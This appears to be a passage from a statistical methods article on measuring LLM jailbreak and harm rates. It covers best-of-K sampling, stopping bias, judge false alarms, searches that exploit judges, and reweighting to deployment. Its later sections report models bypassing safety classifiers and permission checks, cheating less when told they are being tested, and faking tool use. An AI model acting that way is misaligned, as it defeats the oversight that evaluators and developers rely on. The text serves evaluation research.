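At an average rate of 1% per try, 100 tries succeed on 63% of prompts if every prompt has the same rate. If the rate varies between prompts with $a=0.1$ and $b=9.9$ (an intra-cluster correlation of 0.09), they succeed on only 22%. For false alarms, the small correlation of 0.01 in the running example's control would lower the 45% to 34%. Running the 100 tries on the control is therefore safer than calculating their result.

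Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the counting rule can matter. They took 100 harmful requests and two Llama 2 chat models, and drew 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, while others that had almost never succeeded occasionally did. As an extreme example, the single-try rate would be 20% if a fifth of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, or if every request succeeded a fifth of the time. The best-of-49 rate would be 20% in the first case but above 99.9% in the second.

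The ranking of two models can also change with the number of responses sampled per request. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tested an attack called GCG, which optimises a string of text added to the prompt. With one response per request, it succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% of those to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, the rates were 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama.

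If each prompt already has $n$ recorded responses, of which $c$ are flagged, the analyst can estimate the best-of-$K$ rate for any $K$ up to $n$. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the standard estimate, which is the chance that $K$ responses picked at random from the $n$ include a flagged one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

The counts per prompt assumed earlier for the running example give these averages:

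| Tries counted per prompt | Red-team prompts flagged | Control prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35% | 0.60% | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 5.4% | 2.9% | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9.0% | 5.5% | 3.5 points |

Subtracting the single-try control rate from the best-of-10 red-team rate would give 8.4 points, more than twice the matched difference.

A benign control with matched tries accounts for the judge's errors, but it doesn't show whether a sophisticated attack works better than repeating the same plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the published comparison that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attacks scored 88% on the same model, compared with 31% for a single-try baseline. The two tests used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly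 comparable, but most of the attack's apparent advantage over the baseline could come from the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the unchanged request as many tries as the attack gets.

### Stopping at the first success

Some attacks stop as soon as the judge flags a response. If a prompt is flagged on its $n$th try, it is tempting to record a success rate of $1/n$ and average these rates over prompts. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the expected result when the true rate is $p$:

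$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\right]=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

For $p=1\%$ this is 4.7%. A prompt that happens to succeed on its first try contributes 100% to the average, and no run of failures can offset that because no prompt can contribute less than zero.

Pooling the prompts, by dividing total successes by total tries, removes almost all of this bias. The expected number of successes equals $p$ times the expected number of tries, even when the stopping point depends on the successes. With 200 prompts at a 1% rate, the team would get 200 successes in about 20,000 tries, and the ratio would be too high by about half a percent of its value on average.

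But pooling gives more weight to difficult prompts, because they take more tries. Suppose half of the 200 prompts succeed 2% of the time and the other half 0.2%, an average of 1.1%. The easy prompts take about 50 tries each and the hard ones about 500, so the pooled rate is 200 in 55,000, or 0.36%. *Cortex* keeps pooled and per-case rates separate for this reason. The share of prompts flagged on the first try is a simple, unbiased estimate of the average over prompts, but it discards nearly all the data, so a team that wants the average should give every prompt the same number of tries.

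Most searches also have a limit. If the team gives up after 100 tries and records a zero, the average estimate for a true rate of 1% is 4.4%, hardly better than before. About 63% of the searches succeed, and their estimates average 7.0%, while the rest are all zero. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that the bias is upward for sequences that reached their target and downward for those that ran out of time. Reporting only the successful searches therefore exaggerates the rate even more. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) similarly finds that clinical trials stopped early for success can substantially overestimate a treatment's effect, especially when they are small.

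Adaptive searching can also push estimates down. Suppose a team tries every prompt once and gives a second try only to those that succeeded. If the true rate is $p$, the measured per-prompt rates average $p(1+p)/2$, about half the true value when $p$ is small. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a prompt with a lucky start gets more tries and drifts back towards its true rate, while one with an unlucky start is abandoned with its low score. Real red teams do all of this at once, so the direction of the combined bias is hard to predict.

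### Checking the results as they come in

A stopping rule affects p-values even when the team pools its counts, because a p-value depends on what other results were possible, and those depend on when the team would have stopped. Suppose a team collects one red-team response for every two control responses and there is no added harm, so each flag has a one-in-three chance of coming from the red-team sample. If the team waits for ten flags and applies the exact binomial test once at the 5% level, it falsely rejects 2.0% of the time. If it applies the test after every flag and stops as soon as $p$ falls below 0.05, the chance of a false rejection within the first ten flags is 9.0%. With this second rule and no limit on the number of responses, the team is certain to reject falsely eventually.

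A posterior depends only on the observed data. If a prompt fails 19 times and then succeeds, the probability of that sequence is $p(1-p)^{19}$, whether the team planned 20 tries or planned to stop at the first success. The decision to stop depends on answers already recorded, so it adds no factor involving $p$, and the posterior is the same either way.

With a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, a prompt that succeeds on its first try has an expected rate of 10%, compared with a raw rate of 100%, and one that first succeeds on its 20th try has an expected rate of 3.7%. These estimates average exactly 1% over all prompts if the prior describes the prompts correctly. A flat prior would give the first prompt an expected rate of 67%, and the stopping bias would return.

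The posterior is also wrong if the team stops for reasons that aren't in the data, such as unlogged tries. Jeffreys's rule needs care because it makes the prior depend on the sampling plan. For small $p$, it gives a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt p$ when the number of tries is fixed, but to $1/p$ when the team stops at the first success. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that Bayesian hypothesis tests are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and hypotheses.

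The review also describes a frequentist solution called e-values, which work like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with one unit and bets against the background-only explanation at odds that would be fair if it were true. The chance of ever having 20 units or more is then at most 5%, so the team can look as often as it likes. Suppose the team decides in advance to bet that half of all flags will fall in the on sample. Each on flag multiplies the stake by $\frac12/\frac13=1.5$ and each control flag multiplies it by $\frac12/\frac23=0.75$. The running example's counts give

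$$1.5^{27}\times0.75^{24}\approx57.$$

This gives a p-value of at most $1/57$, or 0.018, compared with 0.003 for a single test planned in advance. There is still evidence for added flags after allowing for continuous checking, but it is weaker. The bet still assumes that flags are independent and that the background ratio is 1.

### Keeping the prompts that worked

Red teams often save successful prompts and quote the success rates from the search that found them. Those rates usually fall on fresh responses. Suppose the judge flagged 3 of the 10 responses to a prompt, and flag probabilities across prompts follow the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. The distribution for this prompt is then Beta(3.1, 16.9), with a mean of

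$$\frac{0.1+3}{10+10}=15.5\%.$$

That is halfway between the prompt's own 30% and the general average of 1%, so ten new responses should contain about 1.6 flags instead of 3. The expected count falls even though the model hasn't changed, because some of the many prompts with low flag rates get more flags than usual by chance, and picking the highest-scoring prompts favors those. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

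In the running example, all 27 flags came from 18 of the 200 red-team prompts, a rate of 15% over those prompts' 180 responses. With the same prior, the expected rate on fresh responses to those 18 prompts is 8.0%. The other 182 prompts drew no flags, but ten fresh responses to each would be expected to produce about 9 flags altogether. A team that kept only the 18 flagged prompts would overstate their rate and miss a good part of the expected flags.

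Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested saved prompts from four attacks on five small and medium-sized models. The standard practice is to save a prompt after one harmful verdict. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when a saved prompt needed ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count as successful. The rate for an attack called PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. Saving only prompts that had passed ten checks during the search raised the success rate on the ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 points.

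Some of the first drop comes from the definition of success. If every verdict on a prompt has a 98% chance of being "harmful", ten in a row happen only 82% of the time, even though no prompt has got worse. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so Monteuuis and colleagues attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. But a temperature of zero only makes the verdicts repeatable, and they can still be wrong.

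### Reporting the best of many attacks

A team that tries several attacks and reports the most significant has also made a selection. Li and Ma had to deal with this for astronomers who scan many patches of sky. If a single search has p-value $p$, the probability that background alone would produce no result this strong in $M$ independent searches is $(1-p)^M$. The corrected p-value is therefore

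$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

The running example's exact p-value of 0.0030 becomes 0.058 if the attack was the best of 20. The number of attacks, $M$, has to include every attack that the team tried and would have reported if it had worked, not just those in the final report. If all 20 attacks share one control, an unusually low control count makes all of them look successful. The searches are then not independent, so the correction is somewhat too strict.

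Correcting the p-value still leaves the estimate too high. Suppose 20 attacks each truly add 6 caught harmful responses in 2,000, and each has its own control with an expected 24 flags. Each measured excess varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best attack would show an excess of about 15, as in the running example, even though its true excess is 6. Rerunning the winning attack on new prompts and counting only the new responses removes this bias.

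### Searching against the judge

Long searches can make flags less trustworthy even when the false-alarm rate stays fixed, as it has so far. Suppose 10% of goals succeed on a fifth of tries and the rest never succeed, and the judge flags every harmful response and 0.6% of harmless ones. After one try per goal, 77% of the flags are correct. If the team makes up to 100 tries per goal and stops at the first flag, only 19% are correct. The vulnerable goals are soon flagged, so almost all the remaining tries go to goals that never succeed, where every flag is a false alarm.

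An attack that uses the judge's score to choose its next prompt can distort the estimate more, because it may find prompts that lead the judge to make mistakes. If it does, the background ratio $k$ rises during the search, and a control made of ordinary benign prompts can't detect the rise. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) argues that automated red teaming largely treats the judge's score as the truth, and that people should verify the score before a system optimises for it.

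*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers the largest human check. Its team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. One attack, best-of-N, made up to 10,000 tries per request, and another used a judge's verdicts directly to improve its prompts. A judge called StrongREJECT then flagged responses for people to read. They found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the flags were correct. The paper swaps these percentages, putting 78% beside the harmful count, and once gives the total as 6,442 instead of 6,642. The counts agree with its statement that labels became rarer as severity increased, but it would be safer to check the published labels before quoting the percentages.

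This share, the judge's precision, does not determine its false-alarm rate, because the audit covered only flagged responses. The 5,205 false alarms would be a rate of 0.5% if the attacks produced a million harmless responses, but 26% if they produced 20,000. The same selection affects the paper's main finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip. The four judges were tested only on responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so every harmless response in the test was one that StrongREJECT had gotten wrong. The judges would probably perform much better on a random sample of responses.

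The paper also followed attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful people judged the responses to be. On Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge did worst on responses from the attack that optimised against a judge. It scored 0.48 at separating harmful from harmless responses, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.64 for the version without judge feedback. This is consistent with judge exploitation, but one comparison on one model is weak evidence.

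Beyer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *A Coin Flip for Safety*, reached a more favourable conclusion about repeated sampling. Two people labelled 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The flags were correct for 59% of responses from the usual single sample, and for 54% of those that were the only flagged response among many, where flukes are most likely. If the 400 labels were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of that five-point difference is also about five points, so the difference is not clear evidence that repeated sampling lowers precision.

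Most successful searches had several flagged responses, which is why Beyer and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling is often less affected by false alarms than a single response. If each flag has a 46% chance of being wrong, the chance that five are all wrong is about 2%, but only if the errors are independent. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer about a subject will probably wrongly flag the next four as well, so five flags would be little stronger evidence than one. The paper's adjusted success rates also need checking. Multiplying the single-response rate for GCG on Gemma, 25%, by 59% gives 15%, but the paper reports 20%, and its other single-response figures likewise imply a precision of nearly 80%.

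The two audits used the same judge, but 22% of flags were correct in one and more than half in the other. They sampled different attacks, and only *A Coin Flip for Safety* included best-of-N, which tries thousands of altered prompts, so longer searches may explain much of the gap. The audits also used different labelling rules. Precision measured on one search is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

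*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises keeping the evaluation that guides the search separate from the one that counts the results, which can be done by using a different judge for each. A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and human readers remain better in this role than another model. When Chouldechova and colleagues chose the best response with a separate scoring model instead of the final judge, success rates fell only modestly, but the two models had been trained in the same way. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were each right on 51% to 59% of responses overall, but on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong.

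### Three ways to repair the count

The simplest fix is to freeze the prompts when the search ends and draw a fixed number of new responses to each. The ordinary formulas then apply again, with the design effect for repeated prompts. At the 8.0% rate calculated above, if the team in the running example drew 50 new responses to each of its 18 flagged prompts, it should expect about 72 flags in 900 responses. This estimates how often the saved prompts produce flagged responses, but not how hard they were to find or how common such prompts are. It also doesn't correct for judge exploitation, since a prompt that leads the judge to make errors will keep doing so, and people should therefore read the new flags or a random sample of them.

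To measure the false alarms the search creates, the team can run the same search on benign goals, as in the mock red-team exercise suggested earlier. The attackers need the same number of tries, the same stopping rule and the same feedback from the judge. If 120 of 200 harmful goals and 90 of 200 benign ones are flagged, the earlier formula gives an estimate of 27% for the share of goals with real, detected harm, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 43%. The estimate applies only to searches of this length. It also assumes that searching on a benign goal is as likely to cause a false flag as searching on a harmful one, which the team can check by reading some flagged outputs from each group.

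When each prompt depends on the one before, the whole campaign may be the only independent unit. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. An independent repeat has to start with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the earlier campaign. *Cortex* applies the same rule to multi-step attacks and adds that results with different budgets are not comparable.

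Suppose 6 of 20 campaigns against the model end in a flag, compared with 1 of 20 mock campaigns. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.046. The success rate per campaign is 30%, with an exact 95% interval of 12% to 54%. The 40 campaigns might contain thousands of responses, but the interval is wide because each group has only 20 trials.

Kaur also points out that a campaign's success rate means little unless we know how often the same attack succeeds against a model with acceptable risk. If campaigns succeed against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. If they instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign reduces those odds by only a third.

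| Repair | What it estimates | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New responses to frozen prompts | How often the saved prompts are flagged | The search may have chosen prompts that confuse the judge |
| Same search on benign goals | The share of goals on which a search of this length finds harm | False alarms may differ between harmful and benign goals |
| Whole campaigns as trials | The chance that a campaign with this budget ends in a flag | Few trials, and false alarms unless the team also runs mock campaigns |

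A team can make some of these corrections afterwards, but only if it kept every prompt, response and verdict in order, including those from failed attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

A red team needs none of these corrections to show that a failure exists. If people read a response and confirm that it contains working instructions for a weapon, the model can produce such instructions, however many tries it took and however the attacker chose them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and it is often all the developer needs to start fixing the problem. A flag on a response nobody has read isn't proof, since it may be a false alarm. Even when failures are confirmed, we can't tell which of two models is safer from the counts alone, such as fifty failures in a search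 of a million responses from one model and five in a search of a thousand from the other.

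## From the red-team rate to the rate in ordinary use

Even if the red team fixed its prompts in advance, matched its control well and read every flag, its rate of 0.75% describes only the 200 prompts, or at most the prompts that the same team might have written. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often it will produce harmful outputs in ordinary use, where users send different prompts in different proportions.

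The overall rate of harmful outputs is probably lower in ordinary use than in red-teaming, since red teamers are trying to cause harm and most users aren't. The rate for a particular kind of harm may not be lower, and the test data alone cannot show that it is.

### Why a clean test sets no limit on use

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of ten medical answers in Swahili, but never in other languages. A red team that writes only in English will find no dangerous advice, whether it collects 2,000 responses or 2 million. If 1% of all questions in ordinary use are medical questions in Swahili, this failure makes 0.1% of all answers harmful.

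Kaur gives a general version of the argument, in which $Q$ is the distribution of test prompts and $P$ is the distribution of prompts in use. A test with no harmful responses limits the average harm rate over $Q$ but not over $P$, because all the harm could come from prompts that are very rare in $Q$ and very common in $P$. Any limit on the rate in use therefore needs an assumption that links the two, for instance that no prompt in use is more likely to produce a harmful response than the test prompts are.

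Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure of shared vocabulary, where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the user queries. On a measure of shared meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

These figures cover only ordinary traffic. Real use also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark that is far from ordinary queries could still be close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it is. Attackers matter most for rare and catastrophic harms, so low similarity to ordinary queries is weak evidence of whether the test was good. Similar wording also would not guarantee similar harm rates.

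Developers can directly compare the harm rates in red-teaming and in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives two rates for several OpenAI models, one on "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and one in ChatGPT traffic after release.

| Category | Harmful on challenging prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Harmful per 100,000 turns in use, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
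|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |

No single factor converts the red-team rate into the rate in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4, the red-team rate for violence is about 1,200 times the rate in ordinary use, but for sexual content it is only about 60 times. The rate of non-violent wrongdoing fell to zero in the red-team test but by only about a seventh in ordinary use. Extremist content never appeared in the test, while its rate in ordinary use rose more than fivefold.

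Williams and colleagues also tried to estimate the conversion from past releases. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithms of the red-team rate and the rate in ordinary use across three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in ordinary use. For non-violent wrongdoing, they predicted 0.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 11.4. Three models are too few to estimate such a line reliably, but few developers will have many more comparable models.

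### Reweighting by type of prompt

If the team knows how common each type of prompt is in use, it can combine its results in those proportions. Let $w_h$ be the share of type $h$ in use and $\theta_h$ the harmful-output rate that the test found for that type. Then

$$\theta_{\rm use}=\sum_h w_h\,\theta_h,\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\sum_h w_h^2\,\mathrm{SE}_h^2}.$$

Suppose half of the running example's 2,000 red-team responses answered role-play attacks and half answered plain harmful requests, and that 12 of the 15 excess flags came from the role-play. The rates are 1.2% and 0.3%. If role-play attacks make up 0.1% of real traffic and plain harmful requests 1%, together they contribute

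$$0.001\times1.2\%+0.01\times0.3\%=0.0042\%$$

of all responses, or about 4 in 100,000. The plain requests produced a fifth of the excess in the test but would produce most of this harm in use, because they are ten times as common. Each type still needs its own background estimate.

The sum omits the remaining 98.9% of traffic, which the red team never sampled. Equivalently, the formula gives each response a weight $w_h/q_h$, where $q_h$ is the share of its type in the test. This weight is undefined for a type with $q_h=0$. A team that leaves such a type out of the sum in effect assumes that it produces no harm.

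The control can supply part of the estimate for ordinary use if its prompts are a random sample of ordinary traffic. Suppose people read all 24 control flags and find no harm. The 95% upper limit for harm that the judge would catch is then about 0.075% of ordinary responses, and allowing for the ten responses per prompt would raise it. Ordinary traffic could therefore contribute nearly 18 times as much harm as both kinds of attack combined, so most of the uncertainty about the rate in use comes from ordinary prompts.

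Reweighting also assumes that prompts of a given type produce harmful outputs equally often in the red-team test and in ordinary use. A red team's role-play attacks, for example, may be much more effective than the average user's. Using narrower prompt types reduces this mismatch but leaves fewer responses for each type.

### Conversations that a filter has marked

Companies often run a cheap filter over their traffic and review only the conversations it marks as suspicious. If the filter marks a share $\phi$ of conversations, the overall rate is

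$$\theta=\phi\,\theta_{\rm marked}+(1-\phi)\,\theta_{\rm unmarked}.$$

Suppose the filter marks 0.1% of conversations and 5% of those are harmful, which is 0.005% of all conversations. If only 0.01% of the unmarked conversations are harmful, they make up almost 0.01% of all conversations. Reviewers who read only the marked conversations would then see about a third of the harmful ones, and they couldn't estimate the rest from the 5% rate.

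To rule out a harm rate of 0.01% among unmarked conversations at 95% confidence, reviewers need to check about 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no harmful ones. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be $0.9999^{30{,}000}\approx0.05$. If reviewers miss a fifth of harmful conversations, they need to check about 37,500.

The team cannot rule out harm this rare by subtracting an automated judge's expected false alarms from its flag count. With a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, the judge would flag about 180 harmless conversations out of 30,000, with a standard deviation of about 13 from sample to sample. The harm the team hopes to rule out would add only 3 flags. The team would need people to read the flagged conversations, and would still need an estimate of how many harmful ones the judge missed.

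The team can use the filter's scores to choose some of the conversations it reviews. The natural place to start is the 1% of conversations that came closest to being marked, and checking them takes little effort. If the team reviews 3,000 of them and finds no harm, the rate of harm in that group is below 0.1%, which amounts to less than 0.001% of all conversations. The other 98.9% of traffic still needs its own 30,000 reviews, because harm that the filter fails to recognise can have any score.

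### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids much of the reweighting problem by starting from real traffic. Williams and colleagues take a uniform sample of user turns from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to the sampled turn, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the answer for each kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader scores the new model's traffic so that OpenAI can compare the predicted rates with the observed ones. The GPT-5.6 rates for harassment and sexual content mentioned earlier came from this kind of simulation.

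For GPT-5.4, the observed rates came from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing was 12.0 per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 11.4. For sexual content, the forecast was 92.1 and the observed rate was 110.2. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 and the observed rate was 63.4. Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

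When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time for the categories that challenging prompts cover, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts. Overall, however, assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as using the simulation, because many rates barely changed. The simulation's worst forecast was for a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond, and much less to changes in what users ask.

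None of these rates is corrected for false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would account for 10 of the 11.4 flags per 100,000. Comparing the forecast with real traffic cannot reveal this, because the same grader scores both and would make the same mistakes. OpenAI had validated its graders, but a validation set of ordinary size cannot measure a false-alarm rate that low. At that rate, a benign control would need about a million responses to collect 100 false flags. Reading the 80 or so flags behind the 11.4 figure would be far easier.

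Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, when Anthropic's own staff used the model, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rougher figure includes only what the monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher.

Outsiders have no access to private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, about 100,000 WildChat conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were typically within a factor of three of the real rates. They were much worse for six categories connected with tool use and long tasks, because WildChat has almost no prompts of those types. Reweighting fails for the same reason. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors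 for these six categories were about 37 times larger. That figure can't compare errors expressed as ratios, like the factor of three, because they also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. It may compare absolute errors.

Even simulations based on private traffic can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

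### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A harmful output can be rare because few users send the prompt that causes it, or because the model seldom gives that answer to the prompt. More efficient sampling can help in the second case. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully.

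In the first test, five small models each received 313 plainly harmful requests, 10,000 times per request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, the StrongREJECT judge flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74% of them. But even if the judge wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless answers, 10,000 tries would produce at least one false flag on 63% of harmless requests. The 74% is therefore hard to interpret without a matched control.

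Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that produces harm more often and then corrects for the difference. They make this unsafe version by altering the target model's internal activations. They find the direction in which the activations differ, on average, between harmful and harmless requests, and partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the target model writes answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability that the unsafe version writes it, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

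$$\hat Q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, so both probabilities are available. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, and the target model is 2,000 times less likely to write each flagged answer. The estimate is $200/(1{,}000\times2{,}000)$, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 answers from the target model would most likely include no flagged answers.

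Real weights vary much more. If one more flagged answer were equally likely under both models, it would have a weight of 1 and add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, ten times as much as the other 200 together. The unsafe version therefore has to stay close to the target. Angell and colleagues blend the two models' word probabilities, then switch to the target model after the first few words so that the probabilities cancel for the rest of the answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings, aiming to find the version that comes closest to producing only the target's own harmful answers.

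With 500 to 1,000 weighted samples, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, so weighting reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. This agreement is weakest as evidence for rare outputs, where the method is most useful. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 ordinary samples contain one flag on average and no flags 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no flags from the comparison. They also report a probability of $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to the model Phi-4, which is too small to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

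The estimate can miss harm, as reweighting can. If the alteration makes the model more likely to describe crimes but no more likely to give bad medical advice, 1,000 samples may contain no bad advice, and the estimate will leave it out. The estimate also includes false alarms, because the formula estimates how often the judge would flag an answer. To remove them, the team would have to read the flagged samples and set $h$ to zero for those flagged wrongly. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which an outside red team rarely has.

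The effect of wording may be the most important result for predicting the rate in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that they were large. Of 100 requests, 11% produced at least one flagged answer in 100 samples with the original wording, and 61% did with the worst rewrite. The harm rate for a type of prompt is therefore an average that depends on how people phrase their requests, so no single rate carries over from testing to ordinary use.

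Harm probabilities for many prompts can be used to forecast the highest probability among new ones. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new prompts include one above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. When one prompt in 1,000 exceeds 10%, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. The forecast worked well when Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and tested it on the rest. But they split the rewrites at random, which left rewrites of nearly every request in both parts, so the test prompts closely resembled those used to estimate $F$. Users' prompts would differ more, and they leave a model of ordinary prompts to future work.

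### When the model recognises a test

All of these methods assume that the model would answer a prompt the same way whether it came from a tester or a user. However, models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy identified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests, and misclassified 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of six models. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs too often mentioned that it was being tested.

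Being able to recognise a test does not mean acting on it. Let $r$ be the share of responses in which the model recognises a test, and $d$ the amount by which recognition lowers the harmful-output rate. Recognition then makes the excess rate too low by

$$r_{\rm on}d_{\rm on}-r_{\rm off}d_{\rm off}.$$

The error cancels only if the two products are equal, and they rarely will be. Red-team prompts usually look more like tests than benign prompts do. Even if the model recognised both equally often, $d_{\rm off}$ would be close to zero because the control contains almost no harm for recognition to suppress. If the model recognised 80% of the red-team prompts as tests and recognition halved its harmful-output rate, the running example's 0.75% would correspond to 1.25% on unrecognised prompts, or 25 flags instead of 15. Recognition may also change the wording of harmless answers, and therefore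 the background ratio $k$.

Measuring $d$ is harder than measuring $r$. A crude attack may be easy both to recognise and to refuse, so comparing recognised with unrecognised prompts doesn't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of crudeness. Measuring $d$ requires experiments that change recognition without changing the task.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports one such experiment, which put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%, so a value of $d$ from one model may be useless for its successor. peralice calls the work tentative, and it concerns cheating in one environment, but the fivefold drop for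 Fable 5.2 is far larger than most statistical corrections a red team would make.

In a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that inhibiting that model's internal representations of being tested led to modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, in which case the tests understate misuse. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. Inhibiting those representations would then have removed a defence that also works in real use, and the tests would need no correction for the model recognising them.

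Recognizing that a scenario is artificial can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that the effect on Gemini depended on what it thought the scenario was for. Gemini acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking game. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found a similar difference in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its abilities, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. To test whether the reasoning caused the difference, they inserted such thoughts into answers without them, and 10 of 11 inserted passages moved compliance in the expected direction.

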